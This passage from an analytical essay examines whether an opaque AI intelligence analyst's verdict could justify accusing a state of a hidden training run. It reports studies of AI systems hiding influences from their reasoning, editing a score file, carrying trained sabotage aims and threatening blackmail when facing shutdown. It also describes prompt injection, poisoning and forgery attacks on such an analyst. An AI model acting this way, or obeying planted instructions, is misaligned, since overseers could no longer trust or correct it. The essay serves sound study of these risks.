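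### What Blix and ElBaradei told the Council

The inspectors had been checking many of the same claims on the ground. On 14 February Blix told the Council that his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and had found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. Iraq had still not accounted for large quantities of old material. Blix warned against assuming that this material still existed, but he did not rule it out. He also said that Powell's images of Taji had been taken several weeks apart and that the movements could just as easily have been routine. ElBaradei reported no evidence of continuing nuclear weapons work.

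Blix and ElBaradei reported again to the Council on 7 March. Blix said that inspectors had found no evidence of mobile biological weapons factories, and that he needed months, rather than weeks or years, to finish the inspections. ElBaradei said that all the evidence indicated that the tubes were for rockets. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Powell had left that claim out of his speech, but in January President Bush had referred to Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium.

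The Niger documents show how quickly outsiders can expose an error when they have the evidence. The American embassy in Rome received copies in October 2002. According to Kelley, the IAEA did not get them for several months, and then needed only hours to show that they were crude forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that the CIA agreed with the IAEA four days after ElBaradei's statement.

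None of this stopped the invasion. Powell had already argued that Iraq designed its weapons factories to pass inspections and that inspectors might never find the trucks. On that reasoning, an inspection that found nothing could not clear Iraq. State B would be in the same position if inspectors found no hidden run at the site and state A concluded that B had moved it.

### Whom did Powell persuade?

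Powell had some success with the narrower claim that Iraq was not cooperating fully. RFE/RL (2003) reported that the speech deepened the Council's unease about Iraq's commitment to disarm, although key members still wanted more inspections. In *Security Council United on Need to Disarm Iraq*, an official American report, Aita (2003) likewise found that members agreed that Iraq must disarm but differed on how much more time to allow.

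In *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, published on the day of the speech, the arms control analyst Cirincione (2003) concluded that Powell had won few new supporters for war. He explained that most governments on the Council already believed that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, was lying. They wanted proof that he had the weapons, and they thought an invasion would be more dangerous than further inspections. But even Cirincione thought the claims about mobile laboratories "could well be true".

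After the speech, Britain, Spain and Bulgaria still supported the American position, while France, Russia, China and Germany still preferred inspections. Ten central and eastern European states called the evidence compelling in a joint statement issued the same day, which left them little time to study it. No government clearly moved from opposing the war to supporting it because of what Powell showed. On 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a new resolution without putting their draft to a vote.

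Iraq denied all the accusations, and its ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, complained of "unnamed sources" and said that nobody could establish whether the recordings were genuine, according to PBS NewsHour's *Powell Presents Evidence to U.N. in the Case Against Iraq* (2003). In a letter two weeks later, Aldouri (2003) objected that he had been given seven minutes to answer a ninety-minute presentation, and attached a longer reply. Iraq was largely right about the weapons, but few governments would believe it because it had lied before. It could still respond to specific accusations by explaining the truck at Taji or giving inspectors its rocket records. State B could not do this if it had been told only that a system had estimated a 92% probability of a violation.

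### Cuba, Iraq and state B compared

| | Cuba, 1962 | Iraq, 2003 | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate exhibit | Photographs of missile sites | Tubes, satellite images and recordings, but only drawings of the mobile laboratories | Satellite images and trade records; the intercepts remain secret |
| Length of the inference | Short: experts identified missile equipment in the pictures | Long: from tubes, trucks and informants to hidden weapons | Long, and nobody can reconstruct it |
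| Dissent disclosed | Little known dissent about the launch sites; Stevenson admitted that no warheads were visible | Partly, on the tubes; not on Curveball or Taji | None in the 92% itself, though state A could publish its human analysts' objections |
| Outside check available | Further flights and allied experts; Cuba refused inspectors | UN inspectors were in Iraq, but Washington discounted their findings | An inspection, if state B allows it |
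| Measure sought | A naval quarantine | An invasion | Not yet decided |
| Cost of error | Disrupted shipping, lost credibility and a risk of escalation | A war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, by Kelley's account | From an unnecessary inspection to an unjustified war |

State A's conclusion resembles the American case of 2003 more than that of 1962. It may have genuine images and records, but none of them shows the violation. Someone has to infer an illegal training run from power lines and chip shipments, just as the CIA had to infer a bomb programme from aluminium tubes. The last two rows are different because state A still has a choice. If it asked only for an inspection, it would be using evidence like that of 2003 to support a measure milder than the quarantine of 1962.

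The comparison with 2003 is too generous to state A in one important respect, because the American case rested on arguments that people could write down and dispute. Energy Department experts could object to the thickness of a tube's walls, and State Department analysts could list 38 claims and say what was wrong with them. Their superiors often ignored these objections, but investigators could later work out what had happened. An official who distrusted the AI analyst could question the files it was given, but she could not tell whether it had mistaken a hundred reports from a single source like Curveball for reports from a hundred independent witnesses.

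The AI analyst might still be more accurate than the analysts of 2003. An Energy Department assessment gave the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, but the Army's experts say they never received it. A system with access to every agency's files might have matched those dimensions to the tubes at once. It might also have learned from the same files that Iraq usually hides its weapons, and then treated each failed search as evidence of guilt, as the human analysts did. A more accurate system would make fewer false accusations, but a government would be less likely to recognise the remaining ones before acting on them.

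## In what ways is an AI analyst opaque, and is it worse than a human agency?

State A owns the AI analyst, and its engineers can inspect every number inside it, but they cannot explain why it gave a figure of 92% for state B. Neither the system's internal calculations nor its written explanation gives a reliable account of its reasons.

### Why nobody can read the reasons off the weights

A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote. If those rules added ten points for a new power line and twenty for a chip shipment, anyone could read and dispute them. The AI analyst probably runs on a large language model, a neural network that learned from examples instead. The network produces its output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. Training repeatedly adjusts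 the weights to bring the output closer to what the developers want, but nobody decides what any single weight should stand for.

When the system reads a customs record, it converts each word or fragment of a word into a list of numbers. The network's layers update these lists in turn, and the last layer scores every word that could come next. The chip shipment in the record slightly changes thousands of these numbers, which later layers combine with numbers from the images and intercepts, using the same weights that handle grammar and arithmetic. State A's engineers could print out the entire calculation, but none of the numbers would be labeled "evidence of a training run".

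The 92% may not come from a calculation of probability. A language model can produce "92%" the same way it produces any other text, without a step that adds up the evidence. The companies that build these models do not claim to understand them fully. *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), has a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand".

### The chain of thought as testimony

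Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, explains that the model writes each step to a scratch pad, and this text passes back through the network to help produce the next step. The chain of thought therefore contributes to the answer and isn't just an explanation made up afterwards. But each word also depends on calculations that aren't written down, and evidence can affect those calculations without appearing on the scratch pad. So the chain of thought, like a witness's testimony, may be accurate and useful, but someone has to check it.

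Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) builds on a 2025 study by the AI developer Anthropic, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Two offered a supposed answer key, either in tags attached to the question or from someone who had obtained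 it without permission. A fifth described which answer the automatic grading system would accept, and the last moved the wrong answer to the top of the list.

The experiment took 41,832 runs. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched from another answer to the hinted one, which happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. Another AI model judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. In the other 30.3%, the hint changed the answer without being acknowledged. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models were not clearly better.

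State A should worry most about the hints that resemble ordinary pressures inside an agency. The models' reasoning acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in only 35.5% of cases and the professor's opinion in 53.9%, compared with 79.4% for the illicit answer key. Suppose the AI analyst's files include a note that a minister suspects state B, or the system's estimate from last month. Either could raise the new estimate even if the written reasoning discusses only power lines and chip shipments.

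The exact rates are uncertain. Young did not have people check a sample. A second automatic method, which began by searching for telltale phrases, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because a model can mention the professor without acknowledging that his opinion decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young thinks his more explicit hints partly explain the difference. The experiment also used exam questions, which are much simpler than an intelligence file.

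Readers who see only a model's final answer learn even less. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the model's reasoning and answer for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The method is crude, since some search words, such as "source" and "evaluation", could easily appear in a long text by chance. Still, if state A's ministers receive only the AI analyst's finished report, they may miss influences that the chain of thought would have revealed.

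An explanation can leave out a hint without being false. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have shown that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a fair defence of the chain of thought as a guide to how a model works, but it helps state A less, because its officials need to know which document changed the figure.

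The chain of thought may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Astra's design had already caused alarm because part of the network processes information several times without writing anything down. Kahn reports that OpenAI responded that it had limited this technique to keep the reasoning legible. Two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

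### What interpretability can recover

Interpretability researchers can study a model's internal numbers instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a tool, the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary of the company's model, Claude, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment, including words Claude never writes.

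In one test, the researchers asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. The lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered six instead of eight. This is stronger evidence of how Claude reached its answer than a written explanation, because the answer changed when the researchers changed the concept.

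The lens has also exposed misconduct. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. If the AI analyst read a forged customs record, state A's engineers might find "fake" among the active words, even if the analyst treated the record as genuine in its final report.

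A list of words still falls far short of explaining why the answer was 92% rather than 60%. The patterns the lens looks for make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. According to the technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or part of one). It might therefore show "chip" but not "undeclared training run".

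Outside experts might not accept interpretability results either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts interpretability with the physical measurements used to check arms treaties. For instance, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from the outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring neutrons, and other experts could validate the measurement. Interpretability does not yet produce evidence that AI experts in general would treat as conclusive.

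### What state A can learn without an explanation

State A can still learn a good deal by experimenting on the AI analyst. The simplest step is to log which documents it opened. State A could then see, for example, that the system never opened a report that the site runs a popular chatbot, though it could not tell from the log how much any document mattered.

State A can test which sources a conclusion depends on by removing one and running the analysis again. McMahon, an American intelligence analyst, notes in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) that seeing how a judgment holds up without key information shows which parts of the case are critical. The test does not depend on the system's own account of its reasons. Young similarly compared answers with and without a hint.

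Suppose the file on state B contains satellite images, trade records and six intercepted messages, and that state A runs each version of the file twenty times. The results might look like this:

| Material given to the AI analyst | Average probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Everything | 92% |
| Everything except the satellite images | 81% |
| Everything except the trade records | 86% |
| Everything except any one message | 91% |
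| Everything except all six messages | 35% |

Each of the six messages looks unimportant when removed alone, but only because the other five support the same claim. Without all six, the case collapses. If they all came from one engineer at the site, the accusation depends on one witness. Similarly, removing any one of Curveball's many reports would have changed little. State A therefore has to remove everything from one source together, rather than one document at a time.

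State A can use the test to decide what to investigate, such as whether the engineer was in a position to know about the run and whether state B has discovered the tap on his telephone, but the test does not show whether he is right. For the test to work, the system must start each trial without any memory of the messages, and state A must remove every summary that quotes them. Even then, a change of a point or two may be chance. State A also cannot test every combination of sources, since a file with 20 separate sources has more than a million.

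Repeating the analysis on the unchanged file also helps. If the answers ranged from 40% to 95%, the original 92% would mean very little. If different models agreed, the result would be less likely to be a quirk of one system, though models can share errors.

State A should also test what would change the system's verdict. It could add to the evidence an invented report that inspectors visited the site and found only chips running a chatbot. The system's probability should then fall sharply. If it stayed at 92%, the system would be repeating the mistake of the analysts who treated every failed search in Iraq as proof that the weapons were well hidden. Investigators took months to identify that mistake after the war, but state A could check for it in an afternoon, before accusing anyone.

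### Planted data

State B could plant false evidence for a human or AI analyst to find, but an AI analyst gives it more ways to interfere. In data poisoning, an adversary slips misleading material into the AI's training text. In a prompt injection, it hides instructions in a document that the AI will read. For example, a shipping manifest might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, instructing the AI to treat the cargo as hospital equipment. A third state that wanted A to attack B could use the same methods to make B look guilty.

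An AI analyst, unlike a human one, can also be copied. An adversary that obtained a copy, or a model much like it, could test thousands of forged messages on it and send the one that moved the probability most.

Developers have made some progress against these attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra resists prompt injections much better than its predecessor. When Claude read search results that contained such an attack, Anthropic's lens showed "injection" and "fake". A forged customs record is harder to catch because it need not contain a suspicious instruction. If the verdict depended on a single forgery, the source-removal test would show that dependence. The test would be much less useful against several forgeries that supported one another and reached state A through different channels.

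### Could the AI analyst be biased about rival AI projects?

An AI analyst could also be unfair to state B without outside interference. It may have learned mainly from texts written in state A, where the press assumes that B cheats. The company that built it may compete with B's AI companies and stand to gain if sanctions cut off their chip supply.

The system might have acquired aims that conflict with an honest assessment. Anthropic examined a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even when its output looked unremarkable, the lens revealed words such as "secretly" and "fraud". This shows that ordinary-looking work can conceal a harmful aim trained into a model, but not that any AI system in an intelligence agency has such an aim.

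Evidence about how models treat rival states comes mostly from simulated crises. Fujimoto and Benz describe one study in which five language models played military or foreign policy decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, and some occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 newer models found that they sometimes deceived people without being told to. However, these models were choosing actions, and a model that escalates in a war game may still judge evidence about a data centre fairly.

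State A could test for bias by replacing B's name and other identifying details with those of an ally and running the same file again. Some difference would be reasonable if B had cheated before. But a fall from 92% to 50% would mean much of the original figure came from B's identity rather than from anything at the site.

An AI analyst that appears impartial in a test could still be biased in a real case, because models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for those words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

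### Are human analysts any easier to understand?

People do not have full access to their own reasoning either. An experienced analyst may feel that a site looks suspicious without knowing which detail caused the feeling. People also leave out reasons they do know. For example, no intelligence estimate would list the Energy Department's reluctance to speak out before the Iraq war as a reason for its conclusion.

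But human agencies have ways to expose weak reasoning. Colleagues can question an analyst, and those who disagree can put their dissent on record, as State Department analysts did over the draft of Powell's speech. Since the Iraq failure, American analysts have also had to meet written standards, which McMahon traces to a 2004 law that led to Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive requires analysts to describe the credibility of their sources, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations. Where appropriate, they should also name the signs that would change their minds.

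McMahon thinks AI tools may be able to meet the two standards he examined, which call for separating evidence from judgment and analysing alternatives. A tool would have to cite its sources, quote them exactly and keep facts apart from interpretation. In his example of a surveillance report, it is a fact that a driver went through stop lights, but an interpretation that he drove "evasively". In state B's case, the number of new cooling units would be a fact, and "a site prepared for a training run" would be an interpretation.

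An AI analyst could probably write a report in this form today. It would have more trouble meeting a requirement that McMahon cites from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an explanation correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Young's results suggest that models often fail to do this. Human analysts might fail too, but Directive 203 does not hold them to this requirement. It requires a clear and logical argument, which an analyst can construct after she has reached her conclusion.

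Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA who once briefed President George W. Bush, doubts that decision-makers would accept a conclusion without reasons. According to Breaking Defense, she could not imagine answering a president's question with "the black box just told me so". She also objected that nobody knew what information generative AI was searching or what biases its programmers had. She was more positive about using AI to find overlooked reports or alert analysts to new events. A log of the documents the system searched would now meet part of her objection, but it would not explain why the system reached its conclusion.

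A president can also receive a convincing explanation that is wrong. The CIA analyst who defended the source known as Curveball won her argument with such an explanation. An AI analyst would explain its conclusions just as fluently, so ministers might not notice that they couldn't see how it had reached them.

Refusing to use AI also carries a risk. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study commissioned by British intelligence bodies, that agencies without AI may miss important patterns in the data. The officials they studied were more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to determine causes, and were readier to trust its findings when sources they could interpret supported them. These officials might therefore believe the AI analyst if it reported a new power line at the site, but want other evidence before accepting that the line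 was feeding a secret training run.

If state A runs the tests before it presents the 92% figure to its ministers, it will learn some things that Powell's staff could not, because nobody could make the analysts of 2002 forget Curveball and estimate again. The tests would not produce a specific objection like the Energy Department's about the Iraqi tubes. For that, state A would need human analysts who study the same file and are free to disagree with the AI.

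## Can a track record stand in for reasons?

Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody fully understands how it works. They rely on trials in which patients who took it did better than those who did not. State A could similarly argue that if its AI analyst has been right often enough, ministers might reasonably act on its conclusions without knowing how it reached them.

Philosophers call this position reliabilism. According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), a belief that comes from a reliable process has value even if the believer cannot explain why the process is reliable. The paper's example is a thermometer, whose readings other people can verify. Its maker can put it in boiling water and see whether it shows 100 degrees. To test the AI analyst the same way, state A would need cases where it already knows the answer.

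In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London describes an opposing view that people should trust a computer's recommendation only if someone can also justify it using the principles of the field. For state B, this would mean explaining why these power lines and chip shipments point to a training run.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends relying on opaque algorithms but doesn't think a good track record is enough. He considers an algorithm reliable if it would usually be right across the cases it might be given, including new ones. Evidence of this includes test results, but also how researchers built the algorithm and whether other experts have scrutinised it.

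Durán gives a warning example of a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. He reports that it was right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that it gives anyone grounds to call a person a criminal, because facial traits alone are no evidence of crime.

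State A's tests could mislead it in a similar way if the "correct" answers were its own analysts' past accusations. A system that matched those accusations 95% of the time would have learned to imitate the analysts, including their mistakes.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the AI analyst is calibrated, about 92 of every 100 sites to which it gives a 92% chance of holding a hidden run should hold one. A single report cannot show whether the analyst is calibrated, because a 92% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

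A system can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose that 10 of 20 sites hold hidden runs. A system that gives every site 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help inspectors decide where to look. Another system gives 90% to ten sites, nine of which hold runs, and 10% to the other ten, one of which does. It is also calibrated, and inspectors could use it to decide which sites to search first.

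The Brier score shows the difference. It is the average of the squared gaps between each forecast's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The first system is always off by 0.5 and scores 0.25. The second is off by 0.1 eighteen times and by 0.9 twice, so it scores (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.09.

The score is misleading when the event is very rare. If 5 sites in 10,000 hold hidden runs, a system that gives every site a 0% chance of holding one scores 0.0005, which looks almost perfect, but it never finds a hidden run.

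### How AI forecasters compare with experts

The best public evidence on AI judgment comes from forecasting contests. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). A later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. It may have done so sooner, since the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters.

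The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

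Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. A system can therefore score well by copying market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculated that no entrant, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten those prices by 11 August. Nobody runs a market on what state B's chips are computing, so the AI analyst would have no price to copy.

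The forecasting platform Metaculus collects new human forecasts for each tournament, in which a team of ten professionals answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. A negative score for the bots means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 but only −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer tournament. Both 2026 gaps are small enough to be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer.

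An AI also won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, against hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the entrants may not be the world's best forecasters and that the contest covers only four months. Even so, the results have changed some minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks the best language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, a year after writing that they could not compete, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

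The best AI systems are probably about as good as the best people at answering short-term public questions. State A could cite this as evidence that its analyst can weigh news and probabilities sensibly.

### Why concealment is harder

One question in the spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Tesla publishes that number, so the forecasts can soon be checked. State B would try to hide its run, so the analyst's conclusion about it might never be confirmed or refuted.

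State B would also react to the AI analyst. If it learned that state A looks for new power lines, it could bury them or divide the run among several older sites. A record built on violators who didn't know what the system looked for is little evidence of how well it would catch violators who do. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer whom Bajak (2024) quotes in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, compares intelligence analysis to doing a jigsaw while somebody steals pieces and adds pieces from another puzzle.

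An AI analyst may also be poor at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* observes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One possible explanation it gives is that forecasters start from what usually happened in the past, which works badly in a field that changes this fast. An AI analyst that reasoned this way could misjudge how much computing power B's developers need for a dangerous model.

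Even when events are public, people can disagree about what happened. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) compares two respected databases of political violence. For Mexico in 2021, one recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and the other 28, because only the first included killings by unnamed armed groups. A forecasting system could look excellent against one database and terrible against the other. State A would face the same problem if its agreement with B did not define exactly what counts as a single training run.

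### Rare violations and false alarms

Hidden runs would probably be rare, which makes a good detector much less useful than it sounds. Suppose the AI analyst examines 10,000 sites, of which 5 hold hidden runs. It catches 90% of the guilty sites and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. On average, it raises 4.5 correct alarms and, because 9,995 sites are innocent, about 100 false ones. Only about 4% of its alarms are right.

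| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 4.5 | about 4% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 4.5 | about 31% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 4.5 | about 82% |

Whether 82% is enough depends on what state A wants to do, since a letter needs less certainty than an air strike.

The AI analyst's 92% can account for this rarity only if the system learned how rare violations are. Suppose state A checked its calibration on a test in which half the sites were guilty. In that test, a 92% report means the evidence is 11.5 times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one (92 divided by 8). Among the 10,000 real sites, the odds of guilt start at 5 to 9,995. Multiplying them by 11.5 gives a probability of guilt of about 0.6%. The system would therefore be wrong about almost every state it accused, even though it had passed its calibration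 test.

State A can make each alarm more likely to be right by examining fewer sites. If satellites show that only 50 sites have enough electricity for a large run, and all 5 guilty ones are among them, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about half a false alarm on average. About 91% of alarms would then be right. However, the 45 innocent sites that remain are the ones most like the guilty sites. If the AI analyst also relies on signs of heavy electricity use, it will probably flag more than 1% of them.

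### How much testing would the claim need?

To show with 95% confidence that the AI analyst's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, state A would have to test it on about 30,000 innocent sites and get no false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials with no false alarms, state A can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.01% when n is 30,000.

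A single false alarm among the 30,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the false-positive rate to about 0.016%. Even at a rate of 0.01%, only 82% of alarms would be correct. For 92% to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.004%, and showing that would take roughly 77,000 trials without a false alarm.

Innocent sites are more plentiful than guilty ones, and state A could begin with data centres at home and in allied countries. But a hundred images of one building don't count as a hundred independent trials, because an error on one image will probably recur on the others. The sites should also resemble those in state B, where builders may use different cooling equipment and power supplies. And state A must know that the sites are innocent. If it only assumed so, and hidden runs were as common as in the example, about 15 of the 30,000 sites would be guilty, and correct detections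 of them would be counted as false alarms.

The catch rate is much harder to measure, because governments know of few covert weapons programmes and of no hidden training run that broke an agreement like this one. Suppose state A found ten comparable cases and the AI analyst caught all ten. By the same reasoning, it could still miss up to 26% of violations. The known cases are also biased towards programmes that were easier to discover, so a system that caught all of them could still miss every well-hidden one.

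Historical cases have another flaw as tests. A language model has been trained on text reporting that Iraq had no banned weapons in 2003, so it may give the right answer about the Iraq file without analysing it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, raises this problem, called leakage, with testing AI on questions whose answers were already known. State A could avoid leakage by asking an ally to hide a real training run and seeing whether the system finds it. This would also test the system against people trying to deceive it. But large runs are expensive, so state A could probably afford only a handful of such exercises.

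### Records that outsiders cannot score

The company Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance with 80% certainty, according to Bajak's 2024 report for the Associated Press. The client was an unnamed American government body. The report does not include the prediction's exact wording and date or the company's other predictions, so an outsider can't use it to score the prediction, though it may be genuine and impressive. The other predictions matter because if Rhombus had given 80% to ten invasions that autumn and only one had happened, its record would be terrible.

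The same company worked on Sable Spear, an American operation in 2019 against Chinese fentanyl trafficking. Its AI found twice as many companies as human analysts had, and 400% more people, "engaged in illegal or suspicious commerce". Without knowing how many of these people were innocent, nobody can tell whether the AI was better than the analysts or just flagged more people. American officials nevertheless shared the results with the Chinese authorities and urged them to crack down, an early example of a government asking another state to act on an AI system's findings.

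State A would also be tempted to publicise its successes and classify its mistakes, so State C should give little weight to a list of successes that A has chosen itself.

### Sealed predictions

State A can commit to a prediction without revealing it. It writes the prediction in a file, adds a long random string and runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. State A publishes the fingerprint immediately and the file months later. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and if state A has changed even one character, the fingerprints won't match. Without the random string, state B could discover the prediction early by fingerprinting likely sentences until one matched.

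Sealing a prediction proves when state A made it, but A could still seal a hundred and open only the five that came true. To prevent this, A should number its predictions and announce beforehand when it will open each one and how outsiders will decide whether it was right. Outsiders should count any prediction that A refuses to open as a miss. They should also ignore easy predictions, because A could pad its record with thousands of correct predictions that ordinary office buildings contain no hidden training run.

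A sealed record also doesn't show that the AI analyst made the predictions. State A might have a spy at one of the sites and attribute his information to the system. If state A replaces the underlying model every few months, much of the record will come from versions it no longer uses. Opening a correct prediction may also harm state A, because state B would learn which of its sites state A had found and could work out how.

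The most serious difficulty is that many predictions will never be settled. If state B refuses to admit inspectors and no defector or leak reveals the truth, nobody can check the 92% estimate against what happened. State A could build a long record on chip purchases, power-station openings and model releases, which eventually become public. State C would then know how well the AI analyst predicts things that states disclose, but it would still have to guess how well the analyst detects hidden activity.

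## Have courts and international bodies accepted evidence whose method was withheld?

State A could still appeal to precedent, because courts and international bodies have sometimes relied on evidence whose owner refused to explain how it was obtained. The closest examples come from a war crimes tribunal, the International Court of Justice, the IAEA and the European Union's highest court, none of which accepted a bare conclusion.

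### Satellite images of the Srebrenica graves

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the enclave of Srebrenica and killed thousands of Bosnian Muslim men and boys. They buried the bodies in mass graves, then dug up many of them and hid them elsewhere. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN had created two years earlier, had no police force and could not reach the area at first. *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025) describes how the tribunal's chief prosecutor, Richard Goldstone, negotiated with governments for military intelligence. The United States eventually supplied aerial and satellite images of disturbed earth, vehicles and groups of prisoners.

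The United States let prosecutors show the aerial images in court but forbade any discussion of how it had made them. Zdravko Tolimir, the Bosnian Serb army's former intelligence chief, objected at his trial that nobody could verify them, but the judges relied on them. The Leiden Guidelines' *Aerial and Satellite Images*, part of a set of rules drawn from such cases, says the judges had no evidence about the images' origin, how anyone had made or edited them, how to interpret them, or whether the prosecution had received the originals.

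Defence lawyers had raised other objections in the earlier trial of Vujadin Popović and six other officers. They pointed out that someone had erased dates from some of the images. They also complained that the United States had misrepresented images to the Security Council as proof of weapons of mass destruction, apparently a reference to Powell's speech on Iraq. The judges replied that these objections affected the weight of the images (how far to believe them) but not their admissibility (whether the court could consider them).

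The images gained most of their weight from other evidence. Jean-René Ruez, who led the Srebrenica investigation, told the ICTY that his team began by collecting testimony, then looked for the places the witnesses had described, and later exhumed the graves. Sometimes a witness led Ruez to a site, as at Kozluk, and he then asked for images of it. A prosecutor told the ICTY that in a few cases Ruez had the images first and used them to find the site.

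Investigators could check satellite images of suspected mass graves by visiting the sites and digging. In General Radislav Krstić's case, the judges noted that shell casings and traces of explosives and human tissue at some execution sites matched the survivors' accounts. At Tolimir's trial, a forensic anthropologist testified that the mass graves he exhumed near Orahovac in 2000 had been tampered with, according to IWPR's *Srebrenica Mass Graves Allegedly Interfered With*. The tribunal could therefore find out whether there were bodies under the disturbed earth without knowing how the satellite worked.

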